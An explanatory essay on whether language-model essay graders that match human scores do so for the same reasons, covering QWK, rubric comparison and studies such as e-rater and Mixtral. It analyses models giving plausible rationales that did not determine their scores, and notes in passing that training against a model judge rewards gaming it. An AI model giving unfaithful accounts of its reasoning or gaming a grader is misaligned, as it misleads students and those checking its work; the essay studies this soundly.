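# When language-model graders match human essay scores for different reasons

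## Scores, rubrics and the reasons behind a grade

Automated essay scoring is the use of software to give student writing the scores that human raters would give it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, trace it to Project Essay Grade, a 1966 system that predicted raters' scores from surface features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, many researchers have tried the simpler method of giving an essay to a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to generate more of it, and asking for a grade. They usually judge how well the model grades by comparing its scores with people's scores, which doesn't show why each grader gave the score.

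In an invented example, a student writes an essay arguing that her school should start an hour later, and a teacher and a language model each give it a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. The teacher bases the score on the argument, which takes a position and supports it with two good examples but never answers the obvious objection about parents' working hours. The model bases its score on the vocabulary. If the student replaced "detrimental to" with "bad for" and made a dozen similar changes, the model's score would drop to 3 while the teacher's would stay at 4. The original essay is a score-matched case, meaning a piece of work to which the model and the human rater gave the same score, and the scores alone don't show that the reasons differed.

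### How raters and models arrive at a score

Human raters work from a rubric, a written guide to what each score means. A holistic rubric describes the work as a whole at each score level. UC Riverside's *AWPE Scoring Guide*, for a university writing exam, is holistic. Raters put each essay into one of six categories according to its "dominant characteristics". The short description of a top essay covers persuasive reasoning, well-chosen examples, apt word choice, sophisticated sentences and the conventions of written English, but gives no weights for them. When an essay is strong on one and weak on another, the rater has to decide which dominates. The teacher's reason and the model's reason would each match a line in a guide like this.

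An analytic rubric lists separate criteria or rules, each judged on its own. The State of Oregon tells its raters to compare each paper with the scoring guide, not with other papers, and to look for the bullet points that fit it best. Usually several bullets describe a paper, but sometimes one can determine the score, as when "a close retelling" earns a 3 in Ideas. Raters also have to score each trait separately and ignore distracting errors in other traits, such as conventions. If they do, the separate scores show at least roughly where a paper earned its marks. Both kinds of rubric are common in research on language models. Of the 65 studies Li and colleagues reviewed, 37 used analytic rubrics and 26 used holistic ones.

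A language model arrives at its score differently. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on essays that included 24,728 by American students in grades 6 to 10. They told each model that it was an expert essay grader and asked for a holistic score from 1 to 6. One version of the prompt gave little more than the scale, while the other added the full rubric, from "clear and consistent mastery" for a 6 down to "severe flaws" for a 1.

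The model uses the prompt and the essay to compute the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Kucia and colleagues set the model to always output the most likely token, which is a number where a score belongs. Anything in the input can raise the probability of a 4, including the essay's argument, vocabulary and length, and the wording of the rubric. Pasting in the rubric lets the model use its text, but doesn't force the model to check the essay against it line by line. If the prompt also asks for a reason, the model generates it the same way, before or after the number.

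### Measuring agreement with QWK

Score agreement is how closely two graders' scores for the same pieces of work match, whatever their reasons. The usual statistic for it is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). Researchers have used it for this kind of task for well over a decade, according to *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of language models that score children's short answers. QWK runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means identical scores and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The formula is

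QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

Here k is the number of score levels, and Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that got score i from the first grader and score j from the second. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if each grader kept the same spread of scores but assigned them at random. It equals the number of times the first grader gave score i, multiplied by the number of times the second gave score j, divided by the number of essays. The penalty wᵢⱼ grows with the square of the gap between the two scores, so a two-point gap carries four times the penalty of a one-point gap.

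Six invented essays are enough to work it through. Essay C is the one about school hours.

| Essay | Teacher | Model | Gap squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| F | 6 | 6 | 0 |

With six levels, (k − 1)² is 25. The squared gaps add up to 2, so the top of the fraction is 2/25, or 0.08. The bottom uses all 36 pairings of a teacher score with a model score, and their squared gaps add up to 120. Dividing that by the six essays gives 20, and then dividing by 25 gives 0.80. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.08/0.80, or 0.90.

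Suppose the model had instead matched the teacher on every essay except B, and given B a 5. It would agree exactly on five of the six essays, up from four, but QWK would fall to 0.80 because of the squared penalty.

Correcting for chance also keeps a grader from getting a high QWK without telling essays apart. A program that outputs 4 for every essay in the table is off by only one point on average, but its QWK is exactly 0. Something similar happens with real models. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), giving the models example essays moved their average score towards the human average and narrowed the range of their scores, but their agreement with people about which essays were better stayed indistinguishable from zero.

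Li and colleagues found published QWK values ranging from 0.00 to 0.97, many of them below 0.70, the level they cite as preferred between automated and human scoring. In the holistic test by Kucia and colleagues, the best model was Llama 3.1 70B, which is now old. It reached 0.53 with the short prompt and 0.60 with the full rubric, so most of its agreement with the raters was there without any description of what a 6 or a 1 looks like. Training had left the model with some standard of good writing that tracked the raters' scores moderately well, but QWK can't show whether the raters used the same standard.

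### Same score, different reason

Two graders can score an essay for the same reasons or different ones, whether or not their scores match.

| | Same reason | Different reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Same score** | Teacher and model both give a 4 for the argument | Teacher gives a 4 for the argument, model gives a 4 for the vocabulary |
| **Different score** | Both judge the argument, but the teacher gives a 4 and the model a 3 | Teacher gives a 4 for the argument, model gives a 2 for the spelling |

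QWK is calculated only from scores, so it distinguishes the top row from the bottom row but not the left column from the right.

This can lead people to pick the wrong grader. Suppose a second model judges the argument just as the teacher does but scores every essay one point lower, giving the six essays 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. Its QWK with the teacher is 0.77. The first model's QWK is 0.90 even if it scored all six essays on vocabulary, so anyone choosing by QWK would pick it, although the second model shares the teacher's reasons and only needs a point added to each score. Kucia and colleagues recommend estimating a model's usual harshness on a small set of human-scored essays and then correcting for it. That wouldn't fix the first model if it scored vocabulary, because its corrected scores still wouldn't measure the argument.

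Different scores don't show that graders had different reasons either. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) reports very low agreement between several models and human markers of university essays, and low agreement among the models. The study attributes this to the models' reliance on "divergent latent rubrics". That may be right, but erratic scoring would also produce low agreement. The study averaged three runs per essay, which removes only part of the erratic variation.

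### Weighting, validity and faithfulness

The claim that a model grades "for different reasons" can mean several things, which call for different evidence.

The claim that a model and human raters grade for different reasons can be about weighting, which is how much each feature of an essay counts towards the score. For example, the model may weigh argument, vocabulary and spelling differently than raters do. Every grader has a weighting, including a model that outputs only numbers.

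It can also be a claim about the rationale, the written reason a grader gives for a score. Suppose the model explains its 4 for essay C by writing, "The student states a clear position and supports it with two relevant examples, but does not address counterarguments." A rationale is valid if it is true of the student's work and supports the score under the rubric. This one is valid because it describes the essay accurately, and such an essay could well earn a 4 under a rubric.

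This rationale is not faithful, because it doesn't report what determined the score. The model's score fell from 4 to 3 when the essay used plainer words, but the rationale doesn't mention word choice. Conversely, "A 4 for its wide vocabulary" would be faithful but invalid under a rubric that gives no credit for vocabulary.

A teacher can check whether a rationale is valid by comparing it with the essay and the rubric. This comparison can't establish whether the rationale is faithful, because a model could write the same rationale whether or not it based the score on the essay's argument.

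### Why the reasons matter in education

*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint rulebook of three American associations (AERA, APA and NCME), defines a construct as the concept or characteristic that a test is meant to measure. For the essay on school hours, the construct might be the ability to argue for a position in writing. The 2014 edition also applies the idea to raters: if judges are supposed to use particular criteria, someone should check that they do and that irrelevant things, such as handwriting, don't sway them. If the construct is argument, the model's 4 doesn't mean what the teacher's 4 means, and a school that places students in writing classes by the model's scores is sorting them by vocabulary.

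Feedback also becomes less useful. The student with the 4 wants to know how to get a 5. Her teacher tells her to address the objection about working parents, and the model's valid but unfaithful rationale gives the same advice. She follows it and improves the essay, but may find that the model's score hasn't changed. If she appeals, the school will defend the score with a rationale that played no part in producing it. Students also talk to each other, and once they work out that long words raise scores, they will use more of them. A QWK calculated on essays written before anyone knew this may then no longer hold.

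### Agreement as the test for replacing raters

Researchers still usually judge whether a model can replace a human rater by measuring agreement between the two. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) is a recent and fairly careful example. The researchers had 631 German-language responses from university students to tasks in critical online reasoning, in which students search the web for sources and then write a short argued answer or, in the medical tasks, work through a case. Two to five trained raters had scored each response. The rubric is analytic and consists mostly of yes/no questions, such as whether the response reaches a clear conclusion or names the most likely diagnosis. Including an overall score for each of the eight tasks, it has 103 criteria. The researchers tried 15 open-weight models with various prompts, for a total of 523 combinations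 when counted task by task.

For each criterion, they measured how well the human raters agreed with each other, then replaced one rater's ratings with a model's and measured again. If agreement didn't fall, they counted the model as able to replace that rater. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which, unlike QWK, can handle more than two raters and missing ratings. Like QWK, it corrects for chance agreement but is calculated only from scores, which limits what it can show here.

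For 91 of the 103 criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt could replace at least one rater. A second measure, the alternative annotator test, compares how closely the model and each human rater align with the other human raters, with an allowance for the cost of human raters. Models passed this test for 90 criteria.

These are best cases, as Baumartz and colleagues say. "Ensemble" here means choosing the best combination for each criterion, not having the models vote. Only 14.6% of all the combinations they tried across the criteria kept agreement from falling. They also chose the best combinations using the same responses that they used to report the result, and a search over dozens of candidates is bound to find some that do well by chance.

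Human agreement, the baseline for the models, was very low on some criteria. One task asked for arguments for and against using personalised nudges to get people to save energy. The human raters' alpha on whether a response reached a conclusion was 0.035, barely above chance. Replacing one rater with a model raised it to 0.471. This increase is weak evidence that the model grades well, because one rater seems to have scored this criterion differently from the others, and replacing an outlier tends to raise agreement whatever the replacement.

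Baumartz and colleagues distinguish agreement from correctness. They point out that agreement can rise because a model replaced the only rater who was right, or fall because the model was more accurate than the human raters. They still want human validation for each task and criterion before anyone uses such a system. But that validation also compares scores, so it wouldn't show why a model answered yes. For example, a model could answer yes to "reaches a clear conclusion" because of the conclusion itself or because the essay contains the words "in conclusion".

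The human raters in the same study also agreed less on individual criteria than on the overall score. On the nudging task, their alpha was 0.173 for economic argumentation and 0.302 for coherence, but 0.653 for the overall score calculated from those and the other criteria. Raters who disagreed about what a student had got right still arrived at similar totals, since differences on single criteria can cancel out in the sum.

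## How graders with different criteria reach the same scores

Graders with different criteria can reach the same scores because their differences cancel out, as with Baumartz and colleagues' raters. They can also agree because students who argue well tend to write well in other respects, so a grader who looks only at language will favour many of the same essays as one who looks only at argument. On a scale with few points, where most essays score near the middle, some scores also match by chance.

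### Correlated traits

Suppose graders respond to only two traits of an essay, argument and language. Each trait is measured in standard deviations from the average essay, so an essay at +1 is better than about 84% of essays on that trait. The correlation between the traits is r. If r is 0, students with strong arguments are no more likely than anyone else to have strong language, and if r is 1, the two always go together.

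Grader A's total is 0.8 times the argument plus 0.2 times the language. Grader B swaps the weights. Let w stand for A's weights, v for B's, and Σ for the covariance matrix of the traits, which has 1 on the diagonal and r off it. The correlation between the two graders' totals is

wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw · vᵀΣv) = (0.32 + 0.68r) / (0.68 + 0.32r)

| Correlation of the traits (r) | Correlation of the totals | Essays whose traits are at least 2 standard deviations apart |
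|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 5% |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 1% |

(The last column assumes that the traits follow a normal distribution.)

At r = 0.7 the two graders look almost interchangeable, although each gives four times as much weight to the trait that the other plays down. In a more extreme case, one grader considers only the argument and the other only the language. Their totals correlate at exactly r, so they can reach 0.7 without sharing any criterion. If their scores have the same average and spread, their QWK will also be roughly 0.7, the level that Li and colleagues cite as preferred.

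An essay with a strong argument (+1) and weak language (−1) gets 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 from grader A, well above average, and 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 from grader B, well below average. A higher r makes such essays rarer but doesn't narrow this gap.

Subtracting B's total from A's leaves 0.6 × (argument − language). The graders therefore give the same total when an essay's two trait scores are equal, and they disagree more as the gap between the traits widens. Under the same normal distribution, the 10% of essays with the widest gaps account for 44% of the squared disagreement, whatever the value of r. An average over the whole class mixes these essays with many on which the choice of grader hardly matters. At r = 0.7, a trial on 100 essays would include about one with a gap as wide as the example's. Its writer might be a student who reasons well in a second language, and her grade depends heavily on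 which grader she gets.

Researchers usually have to estimate r, the correlation between traits, from raters' scores for each trait. These estimates may be too high because a rater who likes an essay tends to mark it up on everything (the halo effect). Essays that are strong on some traits and weak on others may therefore be more common than they appear from the scores.

### Differences that cancel in the total

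Two graders can give every criterion the same weight and still disagree about how well an essay meets each one. *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) studied 50 essays of about 1,500 words by first-year bioscience students at a UK university. A single academic had marked each essay, along with a log of how the student produced it, on seven criteria, including content, organisation and presentation. The researchers had two ChatGPT models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, mark the same work. Newer models have since replaced both.

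The researchers tried four prompting conditions. In one, the model got only the rubric and the essay. In another, it got the rubric and then marked the essays one after another in the same chat. The other two added human marks as context, either alone or with the marker's feedback. The models marked only the seven criteria, and the researchers combined these marks into an overall mark using the course's weights, so any difference between a model's overall mark and the academic's came from the criterion marks.

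| Model's mark minus human mark, out of 100 | Overall mark | Single criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the 50 essays | −3.6 to +7.3 | −8.0 to +16.1 |
| Individual essays | −24 to +21 | −37 to +40 |

(The bottom-right range is for organisation, the criterion with the widest gaps.)

GPT-4o with only the rubric came closest to the human average overall mark of 66.1, scoring 1.2 higher, a difference that could easily be chance. But it marked presentation 8 points lower than the academics did, so it must have given higher marks than they did on other criteria. Anyone choosing a grader by average overall mark would choose this one, and its students would get misleading advice about their presentation.

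Averaging accounts for some of this shrinkage. If a grader's errors on seven equally weighted criteria were unrelated, a typical error of 10 points on each would leave a typical error of only 3.8 points in the average (10/√7), because some of the errors would cancel. Errors in the same direction don't cancel, though, and gaps of more than 20 points in the overall mark suggest that for some essays most of the errors ran the same way.

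Despite the similar averages, the models' marks also rose very little as the human marks rose. Kay and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which each extra human mark raised the language model's predicted mark by only 0.038, where perfect agreement would give 1. An essay with an overall human mark of 50 had a predicted model mark of about 66, and an essay with 80 had one of about 67. The averages were still close because the human marks averaged 66 as well.

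Erratic scoring doesn't seem to explain this. When GPT-4o marked 15 of the essays five times each with only the rubric, its overall mark for an essay typically varied by about 1.5 points, and it separated the stronger essays from the weaker ones in much the same way each time. That hints at a stable standard different from the academics', but the repeat test covered only one condition, and with one human mark per essay, nobody can tell how far a second academic would have disagreed with the first. Kay and colleagues say that essay marks vary a lot between human markers, and suggest comparing models with a consensus mark instead.

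### Short scales and matches by luck

Two graders match more often by chance when their scores cluster around the same few levels. Suppose both use a scale from 1 to 6 and each gives 35% of essays a 3, 35% a 4, 10% each a 2 and a 5, and 5% each a 1 and a 6. If their scores are unrelated, they will match exactly on 27% of essays and come within one point on about two-thirds. If they spread their scores evenly over the six levels, those figures would be 17% and 44%.

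QWK corrects for chance agreement and would be 0 in both cases. But the correction applies to the whole set of essays, so it doesn't show which individual matches happened by chance. Anyone who collects essays with matching scores to compare the graders' reasons will therefore include chance matches too.

A short scale can also hide disagreement between graders. Suppose a school reports only a fail, a pass or a distinction, and a pass covers every total from −0.7 to +0.7. At r = 0.7, a little over half of all essays receive a pass. The essay with the strong argument and weak language gets +0.6 from grader A and −0.6 from grader B, so it receives a pass from both, even though A's total is just below a distinction and B's is just above a fail.

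### Engines that scored by proxy

Essay-scoring software relied on correlated traits long before language models. Ellis Page, who created Project Essay Grade, called the qualities he wanted to measure "trins", for intrinsic, and the surface features his program counted "proxes", for proxies. *Toward Theoretically Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring* (Bennett and Ben-Simon, 2005) reports that the 1966 version used about 30 proxes, weighted by regression to match the scores people had given a set of essays as closely as possible.

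The program did well on the usual test, agreement with human raters. In a 1995 trial of a later version on essays from a teacher licensing exam, the scores of pairs of human raters correlated at 0.65 on average, while the program's scores correlated with the raters' at 0.74. A program can agree with people better than they agree with each other because it always gives the same essay the same score and its weights are fitted to their scores.

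Bennett and Ben-Simon asked whether anyone should care how a machine reaches its scores if they match people's, and argued that they should. They worked with e-rater, an engine from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the company behind the GRE exam for graduate school applicants. Two committees of five writing experts each decided how much e-rater's five groups of features ought to count in essays by American eighth-graders. The first committee saw e-rater's usual weights before settling on its own, while the second didn't. For one of the two essay tasks, the final weights in per cent were:

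| | Committee 1 | Committee 2 | e-rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics and style | 25 | 23 | 43 |
| Organisation and development | 24 | 29 | 14 |
| Vocabulary specific to the topic | 19 | 40 | 6 |
| Word complexity | 13 | 6 | 8 |
| Length | 19 | 2 | 30 |

Regression set e-rater's weights except the one for length, which ETS fixed at 30% so that length wouldn't count for too much.

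The researchers then scored essays with each set of weights. Committee 1 had cut the weight on grammar and style by almost half and tripled the weight on topic vocabulary, yet its scores generally behaved much like e-rater's usual ones. The two-trait calculation predicts this kind of result when features are correlated. Committee 2 had given length almost no weight, and its scores agreed with human scores considerably less often. Correlation between features can therefore keep scores similar after a fairly large change in weights, but not after every change.

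The regression weights don't show what the human raters cared about, either. The engine measured organisation crudely, partly by counting units such as a thesis or a conclusion. If raters valued organisation highly, some of the weight would go to other features common in well-organised essays, including length. Keywords can similarly stand in for what raters value in short science answers.

### Is a good proxy good enough?

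One defence of this kind of grading is that a school wants the score a rater would give, so anything that predicts it well will do. ETS reports a version of this argument in its collected research on the GRE, where it says engines and raters agree because the ability to produce text is related to the ability to deal with complex issues. A study of about 1,700 prospective graduate students offers some evidence. E-rater's scores correlated at 0.27 with grades in writing-intensive courses, compared with 0.29 for a single human rater. The defence seems reasonable for a rough, cheap ranking of ordinary essays.

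But it needs the traits to stay correlated in the essays the engine later scores. When ETS analysed more than 750,000 GRE essays from 2006 and 2007, the average scores from e-rater and from people differed by no more than 0.02 standard deviations. For test takers in China, however, e-rater's scores on one type of essay were as much as 0.60 standard deviations higher than the human ones. Later research at ETS suggested that e-rater penalised grammatical errors too little, tended to overvalue long essays and sometimes undervalued content. That would favour anyone who wrote long essays with many errors, even if they weren't trying to trick the engine. This may not fully explain the gap, since test takers in Taiwan showed no such gap, a contrast ETS found puzzling. ETS decided to use e-rater only as a check on a human rater, with a second person reading the essay when the two scores differed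 by more than half a point. Barkaoui and Woodworth describe the general pattern as engines and raters giving "similar marks for different reasons".

The defence also holds only if students don't write for the grader. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) tested what happens when they do. According to ETS, the researchers invited writing experts to trick e-rater, and 27 people, from undergraduates to linguistics professors and ETS's own assessment specialists, sent in essays. The researchers told the writers how e-rater worked, including which cue words it looked for, and asked each of them for two essays on each of two GRE questions, one that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low. Two trained readers then scored the 63 essays by the normal GRE criteria without knowing what each writer was trying to do.

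Writers found it easier to get an undeserved high score than an undeserved low one. Of the 30 essays meant to score too high, 26 got more from e-rater than the readers' average, and 20 of those beat it by at least a full point. Writers succeeded with only 10 of the 24 essays meant to score too low. The two readers came within a point of each other on 92% of the essays, but e-rater came within a point of a reader on only about 65%. In the study of prospective graduate students, who weren't trying to trick e-rater, the figures had been 99% and 93%. The readers' scores correlated at 0.82 with each other, and at 0.42 and 0.37 with e-rater's.

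The most effective trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times, which adds length but no argument. Rambling or illogical essays also succeeded if they had relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. NCTE (2013), the American association of English teachers, opposes machine scoring. It notes that some essays simply agreed with the question they were supposed to analyse, and that e-rater gave these the top score of 6 while readers scored them very low. Essays that e-rater scored too low had subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions.

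Ordinary test takers would probably have been worse at fooling the engine than these writers, who had unusual expertise and a description of how it worked. The engine is also very old, and a current language model would be much less likely to miss a paragraph that appears five times, although only measurement can show which features affect its scores. Still, the experiment shows that an engine can agree with people on 93% of ordinary essays and fail badly once writers know what it rewards.

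ETS later added flags that send repetitive essays to human raters, which deals with one trick. Perelman's *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* describes a program built to show that students could get a high score from several engines by putting the right proxies into any paper, however incoherent. ETS researchers then reported a way to flag that program's essays too. Training a language model to score well with a model judge creates the same incentive to find whatever the judge rewards.

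Students can now weaken the correlation between language quality and argument quality without trying to trick anyone, by using a chatbot to polish the language of a badly argued essay. If this lowered r from 0.7 to 0 while the spread of each trait stayed the same, the correlation between graders A and B would fall from 0.88 to 0.47, even though neither had changed how they grade.

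## Comparing the model's criteria with the rubric

The most direct way to find out what a model rewards is to ask it for its scoring rules and compare them with the rules people use. *Unveiling Scoring Processes* (Wu, Saraf and colleagues, 2024) did this with short science answers. In one comparison, the model's rules got much worse while its scores stayed about as accurate.

### Matching the rules

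The comparison needs a human analytic rubric, because a holistic one has no separate rules to match. The researcher gives the model the question and the number of score levels, asks for an analytic rubric, and looks for model rules and human rules that mean the same thing. Precision is the share of the model's rules that match a human rule. Recall is the share of the human rules that the model came up with. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high:

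F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One item that Wu and colleagues used describes three dishes of water, one cooled, one heated and one at room temperature, with a red-coated chocolate candy dropped into each. Students must explain what happens to the particles of water and dye. The human rubric has four rules, paraphrased here beside five invented ones from a model.

| Model's rule (invented) | Human rule |
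|---|---|
| Particles move faster in hotter water | Particles move slowly in cold water and faster as it gets warmer |
| The answer names both water and dye particles | The key identifies water and dye particles |
| The answer mentions thermal energy | No match |
| The answer covers all three dishes | No match |
| The answer uses scientific terms | No match |
| No match | The key identifies the particles' motion |
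| No match | The answer is a meaningful sentence |

Two of the model's five rules match a human rule, so precision is 0.40. They cover two of the four human rules, so recall is 0.50 and F1 is 0.44.

F1 treats every mismatch alike. Requiring answers to cover all three dishes is sensible, and the rubric's writers may have taken it for granted. A requirement to mention thermal energy only rewards a phrase, yet it lowers precision by the same amount. Few models would require a meaningful sentence, so even one that got all the science right would probably have a recall of 0.75.

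Someone also has to decide what counts as a match. Wu and colleagues measured how similar two rules are in meaning and counted a match above a cut-off, which the second version of their paper sets at 0.6 for recall and 0.5 for precision. This is quick but makes mistakes. In an item about a ball, the human rule was that air particles inside the ball move faster when it gains thermal energy. The model wrote that the particles move slower at lower temperatures and the ball looks less inflated. The two rules didn't count as a match even though the physics is the same, although Wu and colleagues point out that a student who can explain the cold case may not understand the warm one. A poor rule could also count as a match if it shares enough wording with a good one.

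### Graded examples and the keyword shortcut

Wu and colleagues tested Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model from late 2023 that is now badly out of date. They used 12 items, mostly in physics, from a set of middle-school assessments, and excluded items that asked for a drawing. Experts had written a holistic and an analytic rubric for each item used. For the scoring tests, the researchers sampled 100 human-scored responses per item, balanced across the score levels.

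Mixtral wrote its rules with different kinds of help: the item's holistic rubric, human analytic rubrics from other items, and student responses to the same item with their human grades. In a separate step, it scored the responses with each set of rules in its prompt. The scoring prompt had no graded examples, so any difference in accuracy should come mainly from the rules.

Adding graded responses cut the rules' F1 score from 0.664 to 0.350. But when Mixtral scored with the worse rules, its accuracy fell only from 49.41% to 48.41%, a difference of 12 out of 1,200 responses that could easily be chance.

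| Rules in the scoring prompt | Accuracy | Correct out of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.83% | 418 |
| Mixtral's, written with graded responses | 48.41% | 581 |
| Mixtral's, written without them | 49.41% | 593 |
| Human analytic rubric | 50.41% | 605 |
| Mixtral's most accurate set | 54.58% | 655 |

(The text of the paper gives 33.5% and 50.2% for no rules and the human rubric, where its table has 34.83% and 50.41%. The second version still has this discrepancy, but it is too small to affect the argument.)

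Compared with using no rules, the human rubric added 15.6 percentage points and the rules written with graded responses added 13.6. The latter gave about 87% of the human rubric's benefit, even though they mostly didn't match the human rules.

Wu and colleagues found that many of the model's rules had turned into keywords. One item asked students to explain how their model shows that transferring thermal energy to water changes the movement of its molecules and its temperature. When given human rubrics from other items as examples, Mixtral wrote good rules for this item. When given graded responses, its rules required only that the student's model show the water molecules and their kinetic energy before and after heating. These rules don't require the student to say that heating makes the molecules move faster.

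Suppose a student writes, "My model shows the water molecules and their kinetic energy before and after heating." This invented answer meets both of Mixtral's rules but explains nothing. Another invented answer, "When you heat the water the tiny bits in it zoom around more, so it gets hotter," has the cause and effect right. But it doesn't use the words "molecules" or "kinetic energy", so a grader following Mixtral's rules strictly could mark it down.

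These keywords are a shortcut, meaning a feature that usually appears in good work and predicts its score but isn't what the rubric asks for. Wu and colleagues note that students who write about kinetic energy and water molecules have usually understood the explanation. The keywords therefore pick out many of the right students, much as Project Essay Grade's proxies did. Mixtral was given only a few graded responses, and differences in vocabulary between the good and bad answers were probably the easiest to find.

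However, the examples are a hand-picked case study, and Wu and colleagues don't count how many rules were keywords. The scores were also poor. Guessing would get a third right on an item with three levels and balanced responses. Mixtral did little better than that without a rubric, and got barely more than half right with its best set of rules. This is good evidence that very different rules can produce equally accurate scores, but only at a level of accuracy that no school should accept.

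### Do closer rubrics give better scores?

Wu and colleagues conclude, more hopefully, that bringing a model's rules closer to the human ones makes its scoring more accurate. They ranked their settings by F1 and by accuracy, and the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.943.

The correlation of 0.943 rests on only six settings, one of which had no rubric. With six settings, this value means that the two rankings are identical except for one pair of neighbours that swapped places. Random rankings would agree at least this well less than 1% of the time. But the setting without a rubric would be expected to come last in both rankings. If it did, removing it leaves a correlation of 0.90 over five settings, which random rankings would match or beat about 4% of the time. Those five settings are also variations on one prompt, tested on the same responses.

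Rankings also ignore the size of differences. The fall in F1 from 0.664 to 0.350 came with only slightly lower accuracy, but in a ranking this pair supports the claim as much as it would if accuracy had fallen sharply.

If closeness to the human rubric determined accuracy, the human rubric itself should have produced the best scores. But Mixtral's most accurate set of rules scored 50 more responses correctly. Wu and colleagues suspect that Mixtral follows rules more easily when they are written in its own style, which is plausible. If so, accuracy depends partly on a rubric's wording, and an improvement in accuracy doesn't show that the model has moved closer to people's criteria.

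### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment with current models, so the Mixtral figures are best treated as historical. The nearest recent evidence is in *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026), by Sun, Gombert and colleagues, who needed rubrics for sets of short answers that lacked them. They gave a language model the question, a reference answer and example responses at each score level, and asked it to describe each level. They also generated rubrics this way for two sets that already had human rubrics, and compared the generated rubrics with the human ones.

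The generated rubrics emphasized different criteria from the human ones. For a set of German answers, the human rubric was based on how many scientific questions the student posed and whether variation was present, while the generated rubric was based on depth of understanding and particular biological concepts. For an acid rain item from another set, the human rubric was based only on how many missing pieces of information the student identified. The generated rubric added examples, such as the type or volume of vinegar.

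Generated rubrics can also misdescribe wrong answers. One question asked why a voltmeter read 1.5 volts between two points in a circuit, and the correct explanation was a gap between them. A student who wrote that the points were connected got a 0. The generated rubric describes such answers as showing "a basic recognition of the connection" but lacking detail. It might still sort answers into the right levels, but a student given feedback based on it would be told to elaborate on a mistake.

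When Sun and colleagues trained small models to score with one kind of rubric or the other, the generated rubrics did worse in most settings on new questions from the German set, and the results on the English set were mixed. Sun and colleagues didn't calculate precision or recall, and they treated the generated rubrics as a practical aid rather than a way to learn a model's criteria, so their study isn't a replication of the Mixtral study. But it is another case where a model that had seen graded answers described them in terms their graders hadn't used. Outside education, *RubricRAG* (2026) similarly found that models without examples write generic rubrics that are only moderately close to human ones.

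### Written rules and rules in use

The main limitation of this method is that a model may not score by the rules it writes on request, just as it may not score by the rationales it gives. Writing a rubric and scoring an answer are separate tasks with separate prompts.

Wu and colleagues partly got around this by putting the rules into the scoring prompt. Accuracy rose well above the level without rules, so Mixtral probably made some use of them. But good rules and keyword rules gave similar accuracy, for which there are two possible explanations. Mixtral may have followed both sets of rules, if mostly the same students used the keywords and gave the explanations. Or it may have scored by some standard of its own both times, making little use of the details of either rubric. Overall accuracy can't distinguish between these possibilities, but comparing the two sets of scores response by response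 would help. If Mixtral followed the rules, answers with the keywords but no explanation should have scored higher under the keyword rules. If it ignored the differences between the rubrics, the scores should be nearly identical.

Some graders can work without the rubric. Sun and colleagues trained models to classify answers with the rubric text included in the input, then tried leaving it out, and performance often stayed the same or improved. These were small models trained on thousands of scored answers, so they could learn a scoring standard from those examples. A large model without this training may depend more on the rubric.

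A model can interpret a criterion differently from human raters even when the wording is identical. In *Why Machines Misread Pedagogical Quality* (2026), a model rated questions for students, not student answers. One criterion was openness, or whether students had to produce their own wording or justification. The model gave low ratings to questions that seemed to have one standard answer, even when students would have to explain it themselves. Comparing the criteria would not have revealed this problem, since the model was using the human rubric. Its ratings came closer to the human ones after the researchers specified what counted as evidence for each level and added explicit decision rules.

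The human raters may not have followed the rubric closely either, so a mismatch between the model's rules and the rubric is only indirect evidence that the model and the raters used different criteria.

### Extracting evidence before scoring

One remedy is to make the model find the evidence for each rule before it gives a score. *AutoSCORE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-step method for this. The figures below come from the version of the paper published at AAAI-26, an AI conference.

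In the first step, the model reads the question, the rubric and the student's answer, and fills in a form with a field for each rubric criterion. In the second, the model receives the completed form in a new prompt, along with the question, rubric and answer, and gives a score. In one example, students had to say which plastic was most stretchable and how to improve the experiment. The top score of 3 required a valid conclusion and two improvements. One student concluded that sample B stretched the most, and suggested stating what kind of plastic it was and how much weight was on each clamp. The model recorded a valid conclusion and one improvement, the one about weight, and the score was 2.

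The form left out the suggestion about the kind of plastic. Leaving it out may be right, if naming the plastic wouldn't improve the experiment, or it may have lowered the student's score by a point. A teacher can see what the model left out and dispute it, which a score of 2 alone wouldn't allow.

Wang and colleagues compared this with simply asking for a score, using three models that are all old now. They had 6,656 responses from a well-known set of American student work, made up of tenth-graders' short answers in three subjects and 1,785 eighth-grade essays. The QWK with human scores, without and with the extraction step, was:

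| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.70 → 0.72 | 0.15 → 0.26 | 0.53 → 0.50 |
| Biology | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.09 → 0.06 | 0.70 → 0.66 |
| English | 0.54 → 0.63 | 0.35 → 0.45 | 0.42 → 0.49 |
| Essays | 0.25 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.19 | 0.43 → 0.58 |

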